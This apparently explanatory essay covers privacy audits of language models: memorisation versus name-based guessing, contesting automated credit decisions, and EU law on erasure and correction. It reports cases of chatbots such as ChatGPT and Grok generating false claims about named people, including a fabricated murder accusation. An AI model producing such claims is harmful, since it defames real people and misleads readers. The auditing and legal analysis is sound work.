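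Two of the 11 are based on fewer than ten people. The correct answer for "number of people killed" is presumably zero for nearly everyone, and the models often gave zero by default.

GPT-4o correctly identified 7% of occupations, 4% of dates of birth and none of the 47 heights. Most participants who checked their occupation said it was available online, so if the model were mainly recalling facts from the web, it should have done much better on occupations. It did well mostly on properties with few possible values or a strong link to names.

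Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes. A model that always guessed brown would get these wrong. But LMP2 gives the model the first two letters of the true answer, so it could complete "eye color is bl" with "blue" without knowing anything about the person.

The random beginnings don't balance this hint, because each contains at least one vowel. The letters "bl", "br" and "gr" therefore appear only when the user's own eye colour starts with them. Subtracting the result for "This person" should remove some of the advantage, but the tool gives more weight to how often an answer appears. In a check on famous people, the success rate was between 53% and 54% both with no random beginnings and with 50, which suggests that the random beginnings compete little with the true answer. Two letters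 help much less with a date of birth or an occupation, which fits the low scores for those two. A fairer test would give the same hints with invented names and count how often the model still outputs "blue".

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much such hints can matter. They tested three models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, and measured the longest stretch of the answer that already appeared in the prompt, as a share of the answer's length. For example, if the answer is "blue" and the prompt contains only "bl", the overlap is 0.50. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for email addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for the rest. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with little overlap, successes fell to almost zero.

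When given only a person's name and asked for their email address, the models were occasionally right, but about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name. Answers with a large overlap were highly probable whether or not they had been in the training data, so a high probability alone isn't evidence of memorisation. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may memorise more.

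### A fact, a guess or a default

A correct answer about someone has at least three possible explanations. The model may have memorised the fact from text about that person. It may have inferred the answer from the name, for instance that someone with a Portuguese surname speaks Portuguese. Or it may give the same answer for nearly everybody, such as "heterosexual" for sexual orientation.

Comparing three kinds of subject can help separate them:

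| Explanation | Same answer for "This person"? | Same answer for invented names of similar gender and origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Common default | Yes | Yes |
| Guess from the name | No | Yes |
| Fact linked to this particular name | No | No |

LMP2 makes the first comparison, so it can detect many defaults. But it doesn't compare each user with invented names of the same background, and it drops WikiMem's correction for similar names. It therefore can't reliably tell a memorised fact from a guess based on the name.

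Participants' reports suggest that the model's guesses about people's backgrounds affect its accuracy. Its answers were right 50.3% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% of the time for those who didn't. Having a rare name made little difference, though it should have helped the model identify the right person.

Answers were also right more often when participants had seen or put the information online (60.8% against 32.2%), which suggests memorisation. But this comparison mixes different properties: participants usually said their gender was online, and gender is also the easiest property to guess.

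Facts that are very hard to guess should give the clearest evidence of memorisation. For famous people, 83% of GPT-4o's selected dates of birth counted as correct, while a random guess would succeed less than once in 35,000 tries. The exact figure is doubtful because the scoring accepted answers whose embeddings were similar to the truth, which could include wrong dates. The paper's appendix also lists the share of true dates recovered as zero for all eight models.

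A follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), concludes that outputs can establish what a model associates with a name but not where those associations came from. That is right for a single answer, but comparing answers across matched names can make one explanation much more likely. Suppose a model answers "Portuguese" for Inês Carvalho and for 19 of 20 invented Portuguese names. The name alone explains the answer. If the model also gives her birthplace as Évora, but does so for none of the 20 invented names, it probably associates something more specific with her name.

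That association may still belong to another Inês Carvalho. Adding her city or job could help identify the right person, but Staufer and colleagues warn that such details can also steer the model towards stereotypes. In their tests, adding true facts about a person lowered every model's success rate. The comparison also can't rule out memorisation when the fact matches a common default, because a model that has memorised someone's brown eye colour gives the same answer as one that outputs "brown" for everybody.

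In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) ask only whether the training data contained any information about a person. They prompt a model with the person's name and a few clues, using strategies adapted from investigative interviews, and train a classifier on how similar the model's answers are to one another. The classifier's AUC reached 0.97 for people. Their theory assumes that the model has no web access and never produces correct new facts about people it hasn't read about. A lucky guess from a name would violate the second assumption. Even a correct result wouldn't show which facts the model had learned.

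### What participants wanted

In the survey, 60% of participants wanted to use a tool like LMP2 and another 20% were possibly interested. They were most worried about a model producing their phone number, address or medical conditions. But of those who used the tool, fewer than 3% checked their phone number and fewer than 3% checked a medical condition, so the study provides little evidence about the information that worries people most.

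Participants considered only 4% of the answers privacy violations, and their most common reaction was neutral. Even so, 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them, often because they felt the data belonged to them or they worried about misuse and errors. The question followed a short explanation of the European right to erasure, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

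How to correct an answer depends on why the model gave it. A developer could try to remove a memorised address. But if the model infers from Jane's first name that she is a woman, there may be no separate record about her to delete.

Using LMP2 also reduces the user's privacy, because it sends their name and the first letters of the true answers to the model's provider. Its results may not match what other people see in a chatbot. LMP2 queries the model directly, with fewer safety filters, whereas a chatbot may refuse to answer or look the person up on the web.

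### What access to activations would add

With access to activations, an auditor could test the explanations more directly. They could check whether the model represents the name as familiar, or copy the activation at the end of the name into a sentence about someone else and see whether the model's answer about the birthplace changes. They could also remove the directions for gender and nationality from the activations. If the model then stops giving the right native language but still gives the right birthplace, it probably guessed the language, but not the birthplace, from the name. Activations may also reveal an association that the model refuses to state.

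These tests would have the usual weaknesses of probes and interventions. Activations also don't show which training document a fact came from. To find out, an auditor would have to search the training data for the person's name. Anyone can do this for an open model like OLMo, but only OpenAI can do it for GPT-4o.

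## Using audit evidence to contest an output

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that each loan applicant will repay, and approves those above 80%. Nadia, who lives in a poor neighbourhood, gets an estimate of 77%, and the bank refuses her. If she accepts the estimate, she can pay off a credit card and apply again. Changing one's own circumstances to get a different result is called recourse. If she thinks the bank has misjudged her, she can contest the decision, which means demanding that the bank review or reverse it as it stands.

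Recourse and contesting require different information. For recourse, Nadia needs to know about things she can change, such as her debts. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a challenge often depends on things she can't change, such as her race or age. An applicant can't act on "You would have been approved if you were white", but it could be strong evidence in a complaint. Recourse also assumes that the bank and the applicant are cooperating, but a bank whose decision is being contested may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes.

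### Why the usual explanations prove little

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask when a bank should reverse a decision by its own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe the future, so it sets a threshold τ for the probability of repayment. If *x* is the true information about an applicant and *p* is the true probability of repayment given that information, the bank should approve the loan when

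*p*(*x*) > τ.

In practice, it uses the model's estimate *p̂* and the information on file *x̃*, so it approves the loan when

*p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

Nadia can therefore challenge the refusal if the file is wrong or the model misjudges people like her. She can also argue that she would repay, even if most people with the same file wouldn't. Freiesleben and colleagues show that three popular kinds of explanation don't establish any of these grounds.

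A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as €500 more in savings. Nadia might reply that two nearly identical people should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the other person's approval. Suppose the true probabilities are 78% for her and 79% for someone with the extra savings, and the model's estimates are 77% and 81%. Then the bank was right to refuse Nadia, and its mistake would be to approve the other person.

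LIME makes many small changes to an application, records the model's estimates, and fits a linear formula to them. The formula might show that asking for a larger loan raises the estimated probability of repayment, which seems absurd. That would suggest that some estimates for applications similar to Nadia's are inaccurate, but they could all be inaccurate and still fall on the correct side of 80%.

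The Anchors method searches for conditions that almost guarantee the decision for similar applications, such as a certain postcode combined with a loan above €8,000. Nadia may believe her permanent job is reason enough to approve her. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a conflict between such a belief and an anchor shows at most that the decision on some similar application is wrong.

These are the best cases because the applicant's intuition is correct, which it often isn't. A bank can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for good legal reasons, and a very high income sometimes comes from unstable self-employment. Nearly every model also makes errors somewhere, so finding an error near Nadia's application gives the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

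Huang and Grote see more value in counterfactuals, partly because they only want evidence strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that would justify a reversal. Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which the other paper mostly sets aside. They think an applicant has grounds to demand a review if changing only the applicant's race would have changed the outcome, even if race wasn't the main reason for the decision.

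Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many can be true at once, and the bank may choose to disclose a harmless one. Changing race alone or gender alone might make no difference, even if changing both does. Five yes-or-no attributes give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants be able to test their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. The bank would have to limit the number of tests, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information.

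### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence.

The simplest ground for contesting a refusal is an error in the file. For example, the bank may have attached to Nadia's file a court judgment against someone else with her name. If she proves this and the model's estimate rises to 84% without the judgment, the bank can maintain the refusal only by doubting its own model. A counterfactual would reveal such an error only by luck. Applicants can find errors much more easily if they can see their files and test corrected values.

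Nadia may also have evidence that the model didn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the bank probably has no model that can take the contract into account, so an employee would have to judge how much it matters.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally accurate models. The bank could have trained its model from a different random starting point and got the same overall accuracy but a different answer for Nadia. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Then 70 are wrong if she deserves approval and 30 are wrong if she doesn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

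This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the 30% describes how the bank chose a model, not the chance that refusing Nadia was a mistake. If refusing her is correct, the bank happened to use one of the 70 models that got it right. The models' disagreement is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it doesn't show what that person should decide.

### What an audit could prove about Nadia

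Suppose an auditor gets access to the model's activations and finds that a probe can distinguish applicants from poor and rich neighbourhoods with an AUC of 0.97. This is unsurprising because the application includes the address. It also doesn't show whether the model used neighbourhood wealth in its decision, just as probes could predict race from an X-ray model's activations whether or not the model used race.

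Next, the auditor moves Nadia's activations to the midpoint between poor and rich neighbourhoods, and the estimate rises from 77% to 83%. If random edits of the same size don't have this effect, and the auditor's edit leaves information about her income intact, the rise is good evidence that the refusal depended on her neighbourhood.

The auditor should also replace the address in the application. If that raises the estimate to 83% too, Nadia has a simpler argument that any bank employee can check. If it changes nothing, the model may be inferring the neighbourhood from other details, such as the shops on her bank statement. The auditor can test this by replacing the shops as well. If the explanation is right, the internal edit detected an influence of the neighbourhood that changing the address alone did not.

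A successful edit would show what the decision depends on, but Nadia would still have to argue that the bank shouldn't use it. The edit doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If people with the same finances repay less often in her neighbourhood, 77% may be an accurate estimate.

A difference in refusal rates between neighbourhoods doesn't show whether Nadia's own refusal depended on where she lives. Suppose the bank refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants from poor neighbourhoods and 200 of 1,000 from elsewhere. The auditor applies the edit to everyone in the first group, and refusals fall to 350, with nobody losing an approval. So 50 of the 400 refusals, or one in eight, depended on the neighbourhood. The other 350 people would have been refused anyway, perhaps because of lower incomes. Unless the auditor tests Nadia's own application, we can't tell whether she is one of the 50 or one of the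 350. Her refusal may also depend on her neighbourhood even if the overall refusal rates are equal.

Refusal rates are more useful to a regulator or a group of residents who want the bank to change its model. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 14 experts on the design and regulation of AI, distinguishes collective challenges like this from individual ones. It also distinguishes going to court from other channels, such as an internal complaint. A bank's complaints department may accept evidence that wouldn't be enough in court.

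### The bank's reply

The bank could reply that there is nothing wrong with encoding or using a neighbourhood, and sometimes this is true. If Nadia offers her house as security, the bank needs to know where it is to estimate its value. A model may also encode the neighbourhood without using it. Removing the information then wouldn't help her and could damage the model.

A bank has a weaker defence if it says only that the neighbourhood predicts repayment. In segregated cities, a neighbourhood can stand in for race, as Huang and Grote note about American ZIP codes. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a decision can be correct given the data and still be unfair, because the data may reflect earlier discrimination. An auditor can edit the model's representation along a direction that encodes race and test whether the neighbourhood's effect disappears, although a neighbourhood and the race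 of its residents may be too closely related to separate.

Whether the bank may use the neighbourhood depends on the law and the bank's own policies, not on experiments on activations. The audit matters most if the bank has denied using the neighbourhood. A bank that says it considers only an applicant's finances would have trouble explaining why the estimate rose to 83%.

### What European law gives an applicant

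Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a company makes solely by automated means. Where the article allows such decisions under a contract or with a person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

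In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

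The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a bank could meet this duty and still leave Nadia with little evidence for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support a broader right, which would include testing other inputs and learning whether equally good models disagree. They present this as an interpretation, and no court confirmed it in the judgments they cite. Neither judgment gives applicants access to a model's activations.

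Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies to certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person makes the final choice. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The Parliament and member states reached a deal in May 2026 that, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026), substantially changes how parts of the Act apply. An applicant who wants to rely on Article 86 should therefore check the amended dates first.

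### False statements about named people

A chatbot can harm someone without making any decision about them. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has used this rule in two complaints against OpenAI.

On 29 April 2024, noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT, in Austria. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong birthday for a public figure, and OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the data. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement and then decided that the case was cross-border. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaints unit in January 2025. In late October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending.

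In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed the second, more serious complaint with the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had generated a false statement that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. The Irish commission also took the lead on this case, which was still pending in November 2026.

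OpenAI has updated the model so that it no longer makes the claim, but noyb argues that the false information may remain in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. The information may never have been in the training data, though. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks stress that a model can generate a false claim that appears in no document. They also ask whether every such claim is personal data, and suggest that this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, a short story about Holmen might not be personal data, but a confident answer to a question about who he is probably would be.

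An auditor could investigate where the claim came from by asking the same question 1,000 times about Holmen and 1,000 times about invented Norwegian men. If murder appears in 20 answers about him and one about the others, the model probably associates murder with something specific to his name. If it appears in three answers in each group, the model more likely has a general tendency to invent crimes. There would then be no false record about Holmen to delete, and the best solution might be to make the model decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name. The claim would be false in both cases, so he shouldn't have to prove its origin before he can complain.

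In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, the best-known European penalty against a chatbot developer. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026 because the authority no longer had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The GDPR usually gives cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment. Italy opened its case in January 2024, and the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February. The court held that Italy should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even for violations that had already ended.

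*Establish, Then Escape?* finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement around the launch of new AI systems. But the court didn't clear OpenAI of the alleged violations, and ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish commission to examine them. The fine concerned the legal basis for training, privacy notices, age checks, a data breach and a public information campaign, so it wouldn't have settled Holmen's complaint.

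National courts have dealt with some false outputs under other laws. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok produced a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. In the United States, people usually sue for defamation. A Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters in May 2025, partly because the journalist who had received ChatGPT's false claim about him didn't believe it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October, alleging that its models had produced false claims that he had committed serious crimes. In such cases, an audit could show how often a model produces a claim, but the outcome may depend on whether anyone believed it and whether the company was at fault.

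### Are a model's weights personal data?

If a model's weights are themselves personal data, people's rights to access, correct and erase their data may extend to the model, and anyone who shares or downloads it would need a legal basis. Otherwise, these rights would apply mainly to training data and outputs, and a company could more easily argue that blocking an output is enough.

Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that training turns personal data into abstract probabilities, and Denmark's had earlier compared models to statistical reports. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data can't automatically be considered anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it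 is that someone could obtain personal data from it by reasonable means.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that many language models are personal data. The law doesn't require personal data to be completely accurate, or to be readable by a person, since a compressed file can contain it too. Unlike a statistical report, a model can produce information about a person when someone enters their name. Nolte and colleagues infer from the Board's opinion that most models trained on personal data will qualify as personal data, which goes further than saying that such models aren't automatically anonymous.

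The strongest argument that a model contains personal data is that people can query it by name. If a model reliably returns a private person's address, it isn't comparable to a statistical report. The comparison may be reasonable if the model guesses from a Portuguese surname that someone speaks Portuguese, because it would make the same guess about thousands of other people. Auditors can therefore provide evidence on whether a model contains personal data by comparing its outputs for a real name with its outputs for similar invented names. This evidence applies only to the facts and people they test, since a model may contain one person's data and not another's.

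In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a similar question in copyright law. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because the models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. Copyright law applies a different test, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that weights are too abstract to contain anything.

The rules could change. In September 2026, noyb's *AI* criticised a leaked proposal by Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency. According to noyb, the proposal would put AI companies' profits above people's fundamental rights.

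### Filtering, editing and unlearning

Suppose a model gives out the home address of Anna Keller, the imaginary dentist from Ulm. The company could filter her name, edit the model or try to make it unlearn the address.

A filter blocks certain questions or answers without changing the model. It is quick, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that a company that uses one may sometimes not need to remove data from the weights. To check the filter, an auditor should misspell Anna Keller's name, ask in other languages, and describe her without naming her, for instance as the dentist at a particular practice. The auditor should also ask about other people with the same name, because a crude filter would block true and useful information about them. With access to the model behind the filter, the auditor can test whether it still assigns her address an unusually high probability. If it does, anyone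 who obtains the weights may be able to recover the address.

Editing changes the weights that affect a particular fact. Nolte and colleagues used an editing method called MEMIT to make GPT-J, an older open model, give the US president's last name as "Macron" instead of "Trump". The model gave the new answer to the original prompt, and its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But it still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in different words, so an auditor who repeated only the original question would have wrongly concluded that the edit had worked.

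The auditor should therefore test many new wordings, along with questions that depend on the address, such as which tram stop is nearest to Keller's home. The auditor should also check facts about other people, since some entities share neurons. Correcting the birthday in noyb's first complaint by editing the model would write the man's real birthday into the weights, which he may not want either.

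Unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never seen the data. The obvious way is to retrain it without the documents that mention Keller's address, but Nolte and colleagues estimate that the energy alone would cost up to several million dollars for a large model. They describe faster methods as largely unexplored and far from ready for use. In 2025, companies would also have had to redesign their training process to use these methods, rather than simply adding them to existing models.

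For a small model, an auditor can compare the result with a version retrained without the documents. For a large one, comparing results for Keller with results for invented names takes less computation. If the auditor ranks Keller's true address among 100 false ones by likelihood, it should come about 51st on average across many such tests. If it ranks first, the model still associates her with the address. If it always ranks last, the method has suppressed it so strongly that someone could identify it by looking for the least likely answer. The auditor should also train the model briefly on other facts about Keller. If the address returns, that suggests the method had only hidden it.

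None of these methods is suited to removing a guess based on a name, such as the guess that Keller is a woman. The company can stop the model from making or using such guesses, and an auditor can test whether it has done so with the same swaps and edits as in Nadia's case.

The number of tests matters for every remedy. If Holmen's auditor asks about him 300 times after an update and gets no false accusations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 50 of every 5,000 people who asked about him would read that he had murdered his children. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers with no false accusations, and would have to repeat the test whenever OpenAI changed the model.
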